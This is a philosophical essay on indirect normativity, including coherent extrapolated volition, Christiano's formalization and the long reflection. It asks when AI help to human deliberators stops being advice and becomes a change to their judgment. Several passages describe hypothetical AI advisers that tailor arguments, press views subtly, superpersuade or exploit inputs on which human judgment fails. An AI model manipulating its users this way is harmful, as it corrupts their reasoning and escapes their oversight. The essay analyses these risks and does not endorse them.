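# AI Assistance to Human Deliberators: Where Advice Ends and Enhancement Begins

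## Why protected deliberation needs help, and why help is a problem

Several proposals for choosing the goals of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) leave the choice to deliberators, real or simulated people who would think it over for a very long time. Their considered conclusions would settle what to do or what to value. The proposals protect deliberators from competition, threats and manipulation. But protection does not give them knowledge, and they would face hard questions, such as what a good future would contain and which minds matter morally. They would want information, advisers, debating partners and tutors, all of which AI systems could supply. Such help also affects the people who receive it. It may only give them better material to judge with, or it may turn them into different judges through a change they were not yet wise enough to approve.

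### Three proposals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the approach behind these proposals indirect normativity. The entry *Indirect normativity* on the Effective Altruism Forum defines it as trying to specify an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of stating them directly. The motive is that no programming language has a basic term for happiness or justice, and a programmer who wrote out a definition would build today's mistakes into it.

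Suppose a utility function U gives every possible world w a score. *Indirect decision theory* sets U(w) equal to how good I would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI should then take the action a that maximizes E[U(w) | do(a)], the expected score given that action. This leaves the idealized process unspecified, and the proposals differ mainly in how they define it.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wish we were and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where those wishes agree. To illustrate knowing more, he describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B. To illustrate thinking faster, he imagines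 someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but who would see and prefer a simpler way after another week's thought.

Yudkowsky then extends "thought faster" to include thinking smarter, with more computing power or more neurons. The phrase therefore covers both an extra week of thought, which hardly anyone would call a change in the thinker, and extra brain tissue, which most people would. He draws no line between the two, but he does offer a measure he calls distance, which is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree with the wish. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it looked obvious, and at long distance they would find it incomprehensible. Distance weakens a positive instruction much faster than it weakens a warning. If there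 were an 80 percent chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow, Yudkowsky would count that as a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not as a reason to fill present lives with them.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make the goal precise. He claimed that his was, to his knowledge, the first exact specification to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that it would not obviously lead to disaster if an AI pursued it without caveats. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) describes the construction plainly. Someone makes a mathematical model of one human brain and specifies an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on the good. The utility function U is whatever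 the brain comes up with. In Christiano's version the environment contains a very powerful computer, so the simulated person could write AI advisers, consult copies of themselves, or work out how to alter their own simulated brain.

Nobody has to run this simulation. The essay compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is definite even though no one could ever count them. Mathematicians can estimate that number closely with the prime number theorem, and the hope is that a capable AI could similarly estimate U by reasoning about what the simulated person would conclude.

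The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed forms of protected deliberation for living people. In Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), humanity first reduces the risk of its own ruin to a low level and keeps it there. It then enters a long reflection, a period in which it thinks through its values before taking irreversible steps. MacAskill defends a similar ideal in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). No one needs to model a brain for this, but a whole society would have to put off such steps while it thought.

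These proposals differ in who decides what help people get. Under coherent extrapolated volition, an AI predicts what people would conclude without anyone actually deliberating, and the programmers decide at the start what kinds of improvement the prediction allows. Christiano's simulated person chooses their own aids, alone and with almost unlimited resources. In a long reflection, people would adopt new aids piecemeal, as they do now, and probably before anyone had studied the effects.

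### The bootstrapping problem

Suppose a deliberator is not yet wise enough to finish the task and is considering a change to their own mind. The difficulty concerns their "standards of judgment", meaning whatever a person uses to decide which arguments, sources and further changes to accept.

1. The deliberator's conclusions deserve authority only if the deliberator's standards of judgment are sound.
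2. No wiser authority stands over the deliberator, so the deliberator must approve each change.
3. An approval is only as good as the standards that the deliberator has when giving it.
4. Some changes alter those standards.
5. So a bad change, once approved, can spoil the judgment of every later change, including any proposal to undo it.

People may be unable to judge an upgrade well without the wisdom that only the upgrade would give them. Refusing it doesn't avoid the problem, because they would also base the refusal on their present standards. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* worried that people's moral views depend heavily on their environment and the status games they are playing, and that some of these games make people want to freeze their views against further reflection. Someone who wanted that would refuse good help as well as bad.

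The problem is less serious if each good change makes the next decision safer. Suppose that a deliberator considers a hundred changes in turn, judges each one correctly with probability 0.99, and never recovers from a mistake. The chance of making no mistakes is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If each good change instead halves the risk of error at the next step, the risks sum to less than 0.02, and the chance of making no mistakes stays above 98 percent however long the series runs. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for human beings. Greater ability does not guarantee the second case. A change that makes someone quicker at constructing arguments may bring more drastic changes within their reach without making them better at telling which changes to accept.

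Yudkowsky has a safety rule to trust nothing "until you see that it works better than you do". People can follow this rule for some upgrades. For example, someone who takes a memory drug can check their recall against a written list. It is much less clear how anyone would check an upgrade to their standards of judgment, because the check would rely on the standards in question.

Asking the person afterwards does not settle the matter either. Conscious Entities' *Crimes against consciousness* (2012) gives a deliberately absurd example. A person, A, seeks a modification that will bring greater courage and maturity. The improved A disapproves of modifying personalities and insists on a reversal, but the restored A wants the modification again. A's prior endorsement (approval given before the change) and later endorsement (approval given after it) conflict, and nothing in A's own views determines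 which should prevail. According to the post, modifying a personality attacks the basis of consent. For a deliberator, the case would be worse if the change made A into someone who approved of it, because A would be delighted and no one would hear a complaint.

Yudkowsky puts considerable weight on later regret, and one of his cases shows when that is reasonable. Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. If an AI extrapolated a Fred with less hatred, that Fred would be horrified at the decision. Yudkowsky suspects that if people modified themselves routinely, they would treat this foreseeable regret like Fred's regret at opening an empty box. The example is persuasive because Fred holds the standard that condemns his hatred before anything has happened to him,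 so what he endorses beforehand agrees with what he would endorse later, which is not true of A.

A more general reply to the whole argument is that the right answer may stand out so clearly that almost any thinker will reach it given enough time, whatever happens along the way. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to a bright beacon on a high peak, which draws even travelers who have stopped on a lower hill. If values work that way, bad changes would mostly be corrected eventually. The essay allows the possibility but treats it as too uncertain to bet the future on, which seems right. The reply also assumes that deliberators keep looking, and a bad enough change could make them stop.

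### Too ignorant, or no longer the same judge

Unaided people may not be up to the task, so the natural response of forbidding changes and letting people deliberate as they are could fail. Yudkowsky imagines asking Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, what code a safe AI should run. Fred would need new skills, background knowledge from many disciplines, answers to moral questions he does not know how to ask, and perhaps more intelligence. Even a successful crash course would take years. People today may be roughly as unprepared for the questions of a long reflection as Fred is for this one. Their moral record is not very reassuring either. Slavery once seemed normal to many of those who lived with it, and Yudkowsky thinks some common practice of today could turn out to look as bad.

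Small errors by the deliberators could matter a great deal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* appeals to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone optimizes for it. If the deliberators settle on a utility function U′ that reasonably approximates the correct U, an AI that maximizes U′ may still produce a world very different from the one that U ranks highest.

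It is also hard to say what an unaided deliberator would be. The same essay points out that hunger makes its author less charitable and less sharp, which is a reason to leave it out of Christiano's brain model. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems to ground the empathy on which moral beliefs rest. Whoever builds the model therefore has to make a choice that is already partly moral. The problem is milder with living deliberators, but somebody must still decide how they will live and whom they will meet during those years.

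If the deliberators instead accept large changes, the final verdict may no longer be theirs. Yudkowsky himself wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of the educated Freds. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who cares about hunting success and becoming chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, would eventually end up with every cell off. Learning can turn someone like the hunter into someone like the scientist, but it may do so by replacing the hunter's concerns without working out what they implied. If the purpose was to find out what the hunter would value on reflection, it is at least doubtful that the scientist could tell us.

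Shock at the result of a transformation is poor evidence that something went wrong, so it cannot be a reason to reject every transformation. A seven-year-old might be repelled by what adolescents want, but would still be unwise to refuse to grow up. Similarly, Yudkowsky thinks most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and that giving them a veto would have preserved their prejudices. The child, however, is surrounded by adults who have grown up and can describe the change, while no one can yet describe what several centuries of machine-assisted thought would do to us.

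Without help, deliberators may be too ignorant or error-prone to finish, but if they are helped, they may no longer be the judges whose verdict was wanted. Dai (2019), in *The argument from philosophical difficulty*, surveyed several ways forward, from gaining vast philosophical knowledge before developing technology further to programming an AI to solve philosophical problems by itself, and found none of them easy.

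### Tools as the apparent way out

Advisory tools seem to avoid both difficulties. An advisory tool supplies material or arguments and is meant to leave the person's way of judging unchanged. An enhancement raises or alters the person's capacities or standards of judgment, by any means. A deliberator who could gain enough from tools alone would become more powerful without changing how they judge.

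Real cases are harder to classify. *Normative extrapolated volition* describes someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family, but who would give up the wish after a long talk about how revenge affects civilizations in the long run. The talk may have informed this person by bringing up consequences they already cared about but had overlooked. It may have changed their standards by teaching them to put the fate of civilizations above family honor. Or it may have bypassed their standards by wearing them down. A transcript might read the same in each case.

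Tools would resolve the dilemma only if they left the person's standards of judgment alone, or changed them only in ways the person had endorsed beforehand with a fair idea of what the changes would be. The person would have to be able to tell good help from bad by their existing standards, since otherwise whoever built the tool is doing the judging. They would also have to remain able to check the tool or carry on without it. Finally, their present standards would have to be good enough to finish the task, given better materials. If some moral questions cannot be answered by anyone who weighs reasons as people do now, the person will not reach the answers with a tool that leaves their standards untouched, and a tool that gets them there has probably changed them along the way. Ord, Christiano and Dai disagree about which kinds of help are safe.

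Yudkowsky's example of the boxes already contains some of the options. He could open both boxes and let Fred look, advise Fred to ask for box B, or let Fred choose wrongly so that he learns to take more care. (He could also just hand over box B, burn box A, or secretly move the diamond, but none of these does anything for Fred as a judge.)

Letting Fred look helps him by giving him information. With two boxes, he needs to be shown only one fact, but a deliberator on ethics faces more material than anyone could read, so someone or something has to select and order it. Telling Fred which box to ask for is advice. He may accept it because the reasons are good or because the adviser is persuasive. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought, a research organization, asked Dai how much to worry about "superpersuasion" by AI. The example does not include debate, in which two AI systems would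 argue for different boxes in front of Fred. The hope is that each would expose the other's errors and that Fred could judge the exchange even if he could not have found the answer alone.

Letting Fred learn from his mistakes is tutoring, and the purpose of tutoring is to change him. A successful tutor leaves Fred with abilities or habits of judgment he did not have before, so good teaching is enhancement under the definition above, even though it involves no drugs, surgery or edits to a simulated brain.

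## When an outside aid counts as part of the person who uses it

Most people would probably call an aid an enhancement if it works inside the body, as drugs and implants do, and a tool if it stays outside, as notebooks and tutors do. Tutoring is a hard case for this view because it changes people without touching their bodies. A second test is what the person keeps when the aid is gone. A third is whether the aid changes how the person will judge later proposals, including proposals for more aid. The three tests often give different answers, and a deliberator has most reason to care about the third.

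### Location: inside or outside the body

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued against the idea that the mind stops at the skull. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can turn a shape in imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button that turns it on the screen, which takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to move it into place. If a brain implant turned shapes as fast as the button does, few people would deny that a player using it was thinking. The computation has the same structure in both cases, so Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. Their general rule, known as the parity principle, is that when a part of the world does something we would readily call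 thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the person's thinking.

Clark and Chalmers extend their argument to beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. Inga relies on ordinary memory. Both hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, Otto looks it up, and both walk there. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. If Otto had a twin whose body and brain were identical to his, but whose notebook mistakenly listed the museum on 51st Street, the twin would hold a different belief and walk to a different street.

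Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because of how he uses it. He rarely acts on a matter without consulting it, can easily get at the information in it, and automatically endorses what he finds there. He also consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, which is why he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. A guidebook that someone consults once would not count. They thought the Internet would probably fail too, unless its user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Many more people fit that description now than in 1998, when the paper was published.

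Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic trust ought to worry anyone who designs help for deliberators. On their account, an aid becomes part of a person's mind only once the person has more or less stopped checking it. A deliberator who accepts all of an adviser's advice without a second look has, in this sense, made the adviser part of their own mind.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa thought the whole argument rested on the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with their joke that, for Clark, a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. Nerves are coupled to the muscle they lead to, but they are not part of it. Someone could always carry a rock, use it often and trust it completely without the rock becoming part of their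 memory. Adams and Aizawa say that whether something counts as cognition depends on the kind of process it is. They propose that cognition must involve representations whose meaning, unlike a stop sign's, does not come from social convention. They also argue that brains can handle language and recognize faces in varied conditions, and familiar devices cannot, because brains process information differently.

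AI systems now do both, which weakens those two examples. Adams and Aizawa could still answer that the systems do both by different processes, or that the systems' symbols have meaning only because people gave it to them, so the general objection remains.

Clark replied that the joke misdescribes his view. A post on Aizawa's blog, *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), quotes him as finding it "almost unintelligible" to call any single part of a thinker cognitive, whether a pencil or a neuron. Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, takes up a related point made by the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro. Someone can hold that a pencil is part of the process of calculating without holding that calculation takes place in the pencil. This answers the joke, but Clark still needs to explain why Otto's notebook belongs to the process and a much-loved rock does not, and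 his conditions of access and trust describe only how a person uses a thing.

A deliberator can leave that dispute open. Heinrichs distinguishes the extended mind thesis, that outside processes partly make up our thinking, from the weaker claim of embedded cognition, that our thinking depends on them. Adams and Aizawa's objection applies only to the extended mind thesis. If a bad adviser has corrupted a deliberator's conclusions, they are just as corrupted whether the adviser was part of the deliberator's mind or only influenced it.

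In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, the philosopher Neil Levy argued that interventions in the brain are not especially problematic just because they are internal. He proposed two versions of an ethical parity principle, both of which apply other things being equal. On the strong version, because the mind extends into the world, altering the external props people use to think is ethically on a par with altering their brains. On the weak version, altering these props is on a par with altering brains only to the extent that our reasons for objecting to one also apply to the other.

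Heinrichs rejects the strong version because it also has to assume that everything contributing to a mind's workings has equal moral value. A special gaming mouse may help a player turn shapes as well as a younger rival does unaided, but nobody thinks the mouse deserves the protection we give to the rival's brain. The weak version avoids this objection and is enough for a deliberator's purposes. If an implant is worrying because it could change how someone judges without their noticing, an adviser on a screen is worrying for the same reason, though the implant's risk of infection is no reason to worry about the adviser.

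In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg had already defined the term as "the amplification or extension of core capacities of the mind" by improving internal or external systems that process information. Pen and paper, calculators and personal computers can therefore be means of enhancement, as can education, which they call the prime example. Because the definition covers only "core capacities", an enhancement must improve general powers such as memory, attention or reasoning, not merely a narrow skill or knowledge of one subject.

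They add that drugs are not the only things that physically affect the brain. Learning to read changes how the brain processes language, and conventional methods often leave more permanent neurological changes than drugs do. A device that acts directly on the brain may also not become part of the mind. Heinrichs concludes that transcranial stimulation, which applies magnetic fields or weak currents through the scalp, is too unreliable, too rarely used and too cumbersome to count. Otto's notebook meets the usual tests of integration better than this kind of device does.

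Generative AI fits these categories badly. Otto's notebook returns what he wrote in it, but a chatbot produces sentences its user has never seen, let alone endorsed. It could meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions of constancy, access and trust but still fail their condition of past endorsement. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes "midtended", a blend of "intention" and "extension", as a term for such cases. Its examples are drawing and writing, and the risks it considers include creative atrophy and threats to authenticity.

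Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that we should model AI as a component of its user's cognition. They note that earlier tools supported separate functions, such as memory, while generative AI increasingly synthesizes the evidence and evaluates the options itself. They see danger when AI takes over evaluative and normative work and people do not adapt their role. They propose that people keep goals and value judgments for themselves and leave large-scale inference to AI. That division may suit an engineer or a doctor, but it is less helpful to someone deliberating about ethics, because that work consists almost entirely of value judgments.

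Whether an aid is inside or outside the body has some practical importance. Surgery carries medical risks that reading does not, and closing a program is usually easier than removing an implant. But a deliberator who accepted every aid outside the body and refused every aid inside it would be choosing by a feature that has little to do with how aids affect judgment.

### Removal: what is left when the aid is gone

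David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, made a different distinction in an essay for Nautilus. He divides cognitive artifacts, objects that help people remember, search or calculate, into two kinds. Complementary artifacts, as he calls them, also train their users. Expert abacus users learn to work on an imagined abacus without the real one, and practiced users of slide rules and maps do something similar. Competitive artifacts, such as the mechanical calculator and satellite navigation, do the work in the user's place. Krakauer says that when we lose such an aid, we are "no better than when we started".

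The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, found these definitions imprecise and tried to draw the distinction more precisely. A calculator can multiply 1,237 by 456 almost at once, but it hides the procedure, so the user has no method to reproduce later. On an abacus, the beads in each column stand for units, tens, hundreds and so on, and the user carries from one column to the next by hand. Every step is visible, and after enough practice the user can picture the beads moving.

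Krakauer's phrase "no better" does not mean worse. Taking an aid away could leave people more able than they were before they had it, equally able, or less able if a skill has faded from disuse. Only the last is dependence, and detecting it requires measurement. Clark raised a simpler worry with New Scientist, that extending our minds into generative AI and other online services makes us vulnerable to losing them, for instance in a power cut.

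Taking an aid away tests whether it has changed the person, since whatever remains must now belong to the person. Although both are outside the body, the abacus enhances its users by this test, because they can eventually do without it, while the calculator is only a tool, because it leaves its users as they were. A deliberator who fears dependence should therefore prefer the abacus, and one who fears any alteration of the mind should prefer the calculator.

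If a person performs worse without an aid, that does not settle whether the aid was part of the person or only a tool. Clark and Chalmers note that removing the outside part of a coupled system lowers a person's competence, just as removing part of the brain would. Otto is worse at finding museums without his notebook. Clark and Chalmers would say that he has lost some of his beliefs, and Adams and Aizawa would say that he has lost only a notebook, but both views predict the same drop in performance.

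A removal test can also miss changes if it measures only skills. Suppose someone consults an AI adviser on moral questions for a year and then stops. They reason, remember and calculate as well as before, but they now think that strong feelings about a case are never evidence about what is right, a view the adviser subtly and repeatedly pressed on them. A removal test has to cover beliefs as well as skills, especially beliefs about what counts as a good reason to believe something.

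### Standards: how the person will judge the next proposal

That last example crosses the line of standards, the one most directly relevant to the bootstrapping problem. A deliberator who has accepted a bad aid may still discover the mistake if the aid left their standards of judgment alone, but is much less likely to if it changed them.

Where the aid is located has no bearing on that problem. Removal matters only indirectly, because people who cannot manage without an adviser will find it hard to judge fairly a proposal to give it up. Dependence can also build on itself; as Clark told New Scientist, "offloading begets offloading". Still, someone who relies on a calculator for every sum can be strict about which calculators to trust.

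The same change can increase a person's capacities and damage their standards. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that education can sharpen people's minds but also produce fanatics, dogmatists and "skilled rationalizers". A skilled rationalizer has more ability than before and may well score higher on a reasoning test, but is a worse person to ask whether the next change is a good idea. Bostrom and Sandberg's definition of enhancement mentions capacities but not standards, so it would include the gain in ability without accounting for the damage to standards.

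An obvious objection is that any moving book would cross this line. Suppose a reader in a slaveholding society has never treated enslaved people as witnesses worth hearing, and then reads the memoir of someone who escaped slavery. By the end, the reader does see them as worth hearing, and will weigh testimony differently in every later argument about slavery, and perhaps about other things. The reader did not approve this change in their standards in advance, because they could not have known how the book would affect them. If deliberators had to refuse all such changes, they would have to refuse most of what we call moral learning.

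Books and teaching, like drugs, can change people without giving them reasons they can accept or reject. Bostrom and Sandberg are therefore unconvinced by the argument that education's risks differ in kind from those of drugs because education works through reasons. Schools teach children who are too young to consent or to evaluate what they hear, and adults also absorb a good deal by unconscious imitation or from the way a teacher presents the material. Bostrom and Sandberg cite several studies indicating that studying economics makes students more selfish on average, and it seems unlikely that many of those students considered an argument for selfishness and accepted it. A moving memoir also persuades partly through rhythm, detail and sympathy, so a rule that a person's standards may change only through explicit reasoning would exclude it too.

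It is better to admit that the memoir crosses the line from advice into enhancement, and to ask how far the change goes, how fast it happens, and who controls it. The memoir changes how the reader weighs one kind of testimony but leaves most of their other standards in place, so they can still ask whether the author is honest and whether other accounts agree. Changing the reader's general rule for deciding whom to believe would go much further, because it would affect those checks too.

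Speed matters because checking takes time. Someone who spends a week reading a book then talks to friends who disagree with it, and may read a hostile review or notice that a prediction was wrong. A deliberator who talks to an adviser all day could change their views many times before anyone outside the conversation had examined the first change. Going slowly is not enough by itself, though. Suppose a deliberator accepts a new aid only when 95 percent sure that it is safe, and each aid they accept lowers that threshold by one percentage point. No single step looks alarming, but after twenty aids they will accept another when only 75 percent sure. This invented example shows why someone has to compare the deliberator with how they were at the start, and not only with how they were last week.

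Books and AI systems differ most in who controls them. The memoir's author never met this reader and cannot change the next chapter when the reader begins to doubt. The reader chose the book, can put it down, and can discuss it with others who read the same words. Gutoreva and colleagues describe AI systems that build up a model of each user's preferences and habits of reasoning. Such a system could tailor its case to one person, and whoever trained it would have some influence over what it argued for. If it also recommended what to read next, it would influence both the deliberator's standards and their access to material that might correct those standards.

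These three considerations do not set a threshold. Some books have converted people overnight, and some authors wrote to make their readers distrust everyone else. Those books are well over the line, and a deliberator would be right to be suspicious of them. A philosophy degree changes a student a great deal, but slowly, and the student has partial control over the process without being able to foresee the result. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is safer than a quick, minor change designed by someone else. Of the three considerations, speed is the easiest to limit without first settling what good judgment is.

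### Five aids compared

The three tests give different results for a calculator, an encyclopedia, a stimulant, a language course and an AI system that summarizes arguments.

| Aid | Where it works | What is left without it | Effect on later judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Outside the body | Usually nothing new | Almost none |
| Encyclopedia | Outside | Remembered facts | Usually small |
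| Stimulant | Inside | What the person learned while taking it | Mostly temporary |
| Language course | Teaching outside, changes inside | A lasting skill | Gradual, largely through new sources |
| AI that summarizes arguments | Outside | Conclusions, perhaps without the reasons | Potentially large and hard to notice |

Of the aids discussed here, the calculator comes closest to being a pure tool, though whether it is outside its user is open to dispute. In Gertler's account of Clark and Chalmers's argument, a calculator that someone keeps clipped to them and consistently uses may be part of their cognitive processing system. Even if it is, it has almost no influence on what its owner thinks about justice or about whether to accept a brain implant. The owner can also check its results with pencil and paper, using standards that did not come from the calculator.

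An encyclopedia gives its readers knowledge that they can keep after they close it. Under Bostrom and Sandberg's definition, this need not count as enhancement, because knowledge of particular subjects is not a core capacity. Readers may come to share the editors' view of which questions are settled, but they can compare the encyclopedia with others, and its text stays the same while they do.

The stimulant counts most clearly as part of the person when judged by location, and less clearly by the other tests. Modafinil, developed to treat narcolepsy, improved working memory in healthy volunteers, especially on harder tasks and among weaker performers. Bostrom and Sandberg report that part of the effect seems to come from people holding back their first response and evaluating a problem more thoroughly. This change in how they judge may be a good one, but it should mostly pass as the drug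 wears off, so a deliberator could decide about the next dose while sober. Some drug effects may last longer, since in one study of rats, memory improvements continued after the treatment stopped.

The language course is an enhancement by the removal test, since the point of taking it is to keep the skill. (Bostrom and Sandberg might exclude it as a narrow skill.) It does change the learner's standards, but slowly, and some of that change makes the learner harder to mislead, because they can now read critics whom nobody has translated. A rule against all lasting changes to the deliberator would ban the course but allow the calculator, and a good source of independent checks would be lost.

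The summarizer passes the test of location as easily as the encyclopedia does. On the test of removal it resembles the calculator, because the user gets the result without working through the steps. But a user who loses the summarizer is left with opinions rather than finished sums, and may be unable to reconstruct the arguments for them. In 2009 Bostrom and Sandberg wrote that people often left data storage and retrieval to machines but could not yet outsource to the same extent the knowledge and associations that make data useful. A summarizer does much of that remaining work. It determines how much space each objection gets, and someone who reads a thousand summaries may pick up from them a sense of which objections are weighty. That sense would then affect their judgment about whether to keep using the summarizer.

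## Access to information: how selection and order change the reader

Giving a deliberator information seems to be the safest way to help. Showing Fred what is in box B leaves him free to decide what to do about it. Many philosophers go further and define a person's good as what that person would want if fully informed. If they are right, it is hard to see how learning more could corrupt anyone, since the informed person's wishes are what we were trying to find out.

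In practice, deliberators receive only part of the relevant information, and someone else has often chosen which part they see and in what order. As a result, two people who start with the same views can reach opposite conclusions, even if everything they read is true.

### What a fully informed person would want

People often want things that would do them no good. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. People also fail to want things that would benefit them, like someone who has never tasted pineapple but would love it. On a full-information account of well-being, what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, including what it would be like to live through each option.

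The philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton defended well-known versions of this view. Brandt asked which desires would survive if the person repeatedly and vividly called the relevant facts to mind. Railton asked what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual, less informed person to want. The answers can differ, as when someone who knows a city perfectly has no use for a map but would want their ignorant self to carry one.

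The philosopher David Enoch challenges the reasoning behind all such views. We put a fresh battery in a watch because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery could not make it wrong. Similarly, if a person's desires are what make things good for them, Enoch sees no reason to improve the desires first. Sobel replies that information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing between. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. Tasters clean their palates between flavors, and the organizers vary the order, so that each taster learns what each flavor is really like. These precautions make sense even if nobody knows the winner in advance.

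The precautions work for ice cream because a clean palate returns the taster to much the same condition before each flavor. Learning about ways of life is different, as Sobel himself argued in 1994 in objecting to full-information accounts. To compare whole lives, an informed person would have to know what each one is like from the inside. But some lives are the way they are partly because the people living them don't know about the alternatives. Someone who has spent ten years as a touring musician cannot find out what it is like to grow old in an isolated religious community having heard only that community's music. Even if we erased the person's memories before each new life and restored them all at the end, the person making the comparison would remember every life from a point of view that no one living any of them had.

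Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. She argued that what someone gets out of a fact depends on their temperament, their imagination and what they already care about. Making a person able to appreciate every fact would mean changing their character as well as their knowledge, and she doubted that the actual person would have reason to defer to the person who resulted.

These objections are strongest against full information as a definition of someone's good. A deliberator needs only to be better informed than before, and can learn many facts, such as how many people live in poverty or how a vaccine works, without any great change of character. But deliberators also have to ask which kinds of life are worth creating. For that they would need some acquaintance with lives unlike their own, and Sobel and Rosati thought this kind of information would change the person receiving it.

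### Different routes to being informed

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once leaned toward the view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of them would value. He came to doubt that this gives a single authoritative answer, because there are many ways to idealize a person and they may lead to different values.

Carlsmith asks what he would be like with full information, and guesses that he would need a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" might want to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which compute something for which humans have no concept. Galaxy Joe can only explain it as a bit like happiness. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith knows that he would agree if he went through the same process, but that doesn't tell him whether the process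 would teach him something or turn him into an alien.

He also gives a more ordinary example. An altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to them. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Before reading it, the altruist may regard it as a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards they would regard it as a truer picture of life. Should an ideally informed version of this person have read it?

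One possible test of a method of persuasion is whether it would have worked for any conclusion. If an orator can convince people of anything, their agreement is no sign that he is right. Carlsmith finds two problems with this test. First, people would have become attached to a different hometown if they had grown up there, and we don't usually think this discredits the attachment. Second, the novel would pass the test, because it persuades by its particular content and could not have made the reader believe just anything.

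Choosing the right procedure is as hard as the questions it was supposed to answer. The facts alone do not determine how much imagination or empathy an ideal judge should have, or whether to trust calm judgments over passionate ones. Letting each person choose does not solve the problem, because people are often torn about this too, and some would choose a procedure that locked in their early mistakes. Asking what procedure their idealized self would choose is circular, because we would need to have idealized them already. Later endorsement does not show that a procedure was right, since brainwashing could also leave its victims grateful for it.

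Even a single procedure may have more than one outcome. Carlsmith points out that people's values often depend on whom they happened to meet and which books they read first, and he suspects this would still be true under better conditions. He treats this as an empirical question and allows that different routes might eventually converge, but he guesses that a deliberator's starting point would matter a fair amount. He thinks people must ultimately take responsibility for deciding which processes to trust. That may be good advice for one person working out how to live, but it is less reassuring if an AI will act on the result for everyone.

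### Inputs that human judgment was not prepared for

In 2018 Wei Dai suggested how new information and experiences could make people's moral judgment worse. Machine-learning systems usually do well on cases that resemble the examples they learned from, but they are much less reliable on cases of a different kind, a problem known as distributional shift. They can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has designed to cause errors, often by changing an ordinary input very slightly. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of such problems. He came to suspect that people judge sensibly only within a small, poorly defined range of possible situations.

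An AI that was sincerely trying to help could take people out of that region without lying or having any aim of its own. It could give them so much power so quickly that their moral development did not keep up. It could offer them pleasures that part of their motivation could not resist, like much stronger versions of today's video games. If it searched for whatever people liked most, it would in effect be searching for the inputs on which their judgment fails. And if people asked it for moral arguments, it might produce ones that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

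Dai gives an example that familiar judgments don't settle, because nothing in our past has prepared us for it. Suppose that seemingly sentient creatures evolve by accident inside a computer game. May the player turn the game off? Does it matter whether the player saves the game first, and does saving help if the player never intends to resume it? What if other computers are running identical copies? Leaving the game on isn't automatically safe either, since the resources it uses might do more good elsewhere.

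One critic replied that Dai had the danger backwards, because gut feelings protect us from our theories. Someone whose theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people may have only a gut feeling against it. Dai answered that instincts trained on a narrow range of cases can't be trusted outside that range, though he later suggested that intuition and reflection could check each other.

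Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked. He agreed that quick intuitions would be badly wrong in unfamiliar surroundings. But people can also reason explicitly, and can often tell when a situation is beyond their competence. Explicit reasoning has worked in environments very different from those humans evolved in, while an image classifier can fail on pictures almost identical to those it learned from.

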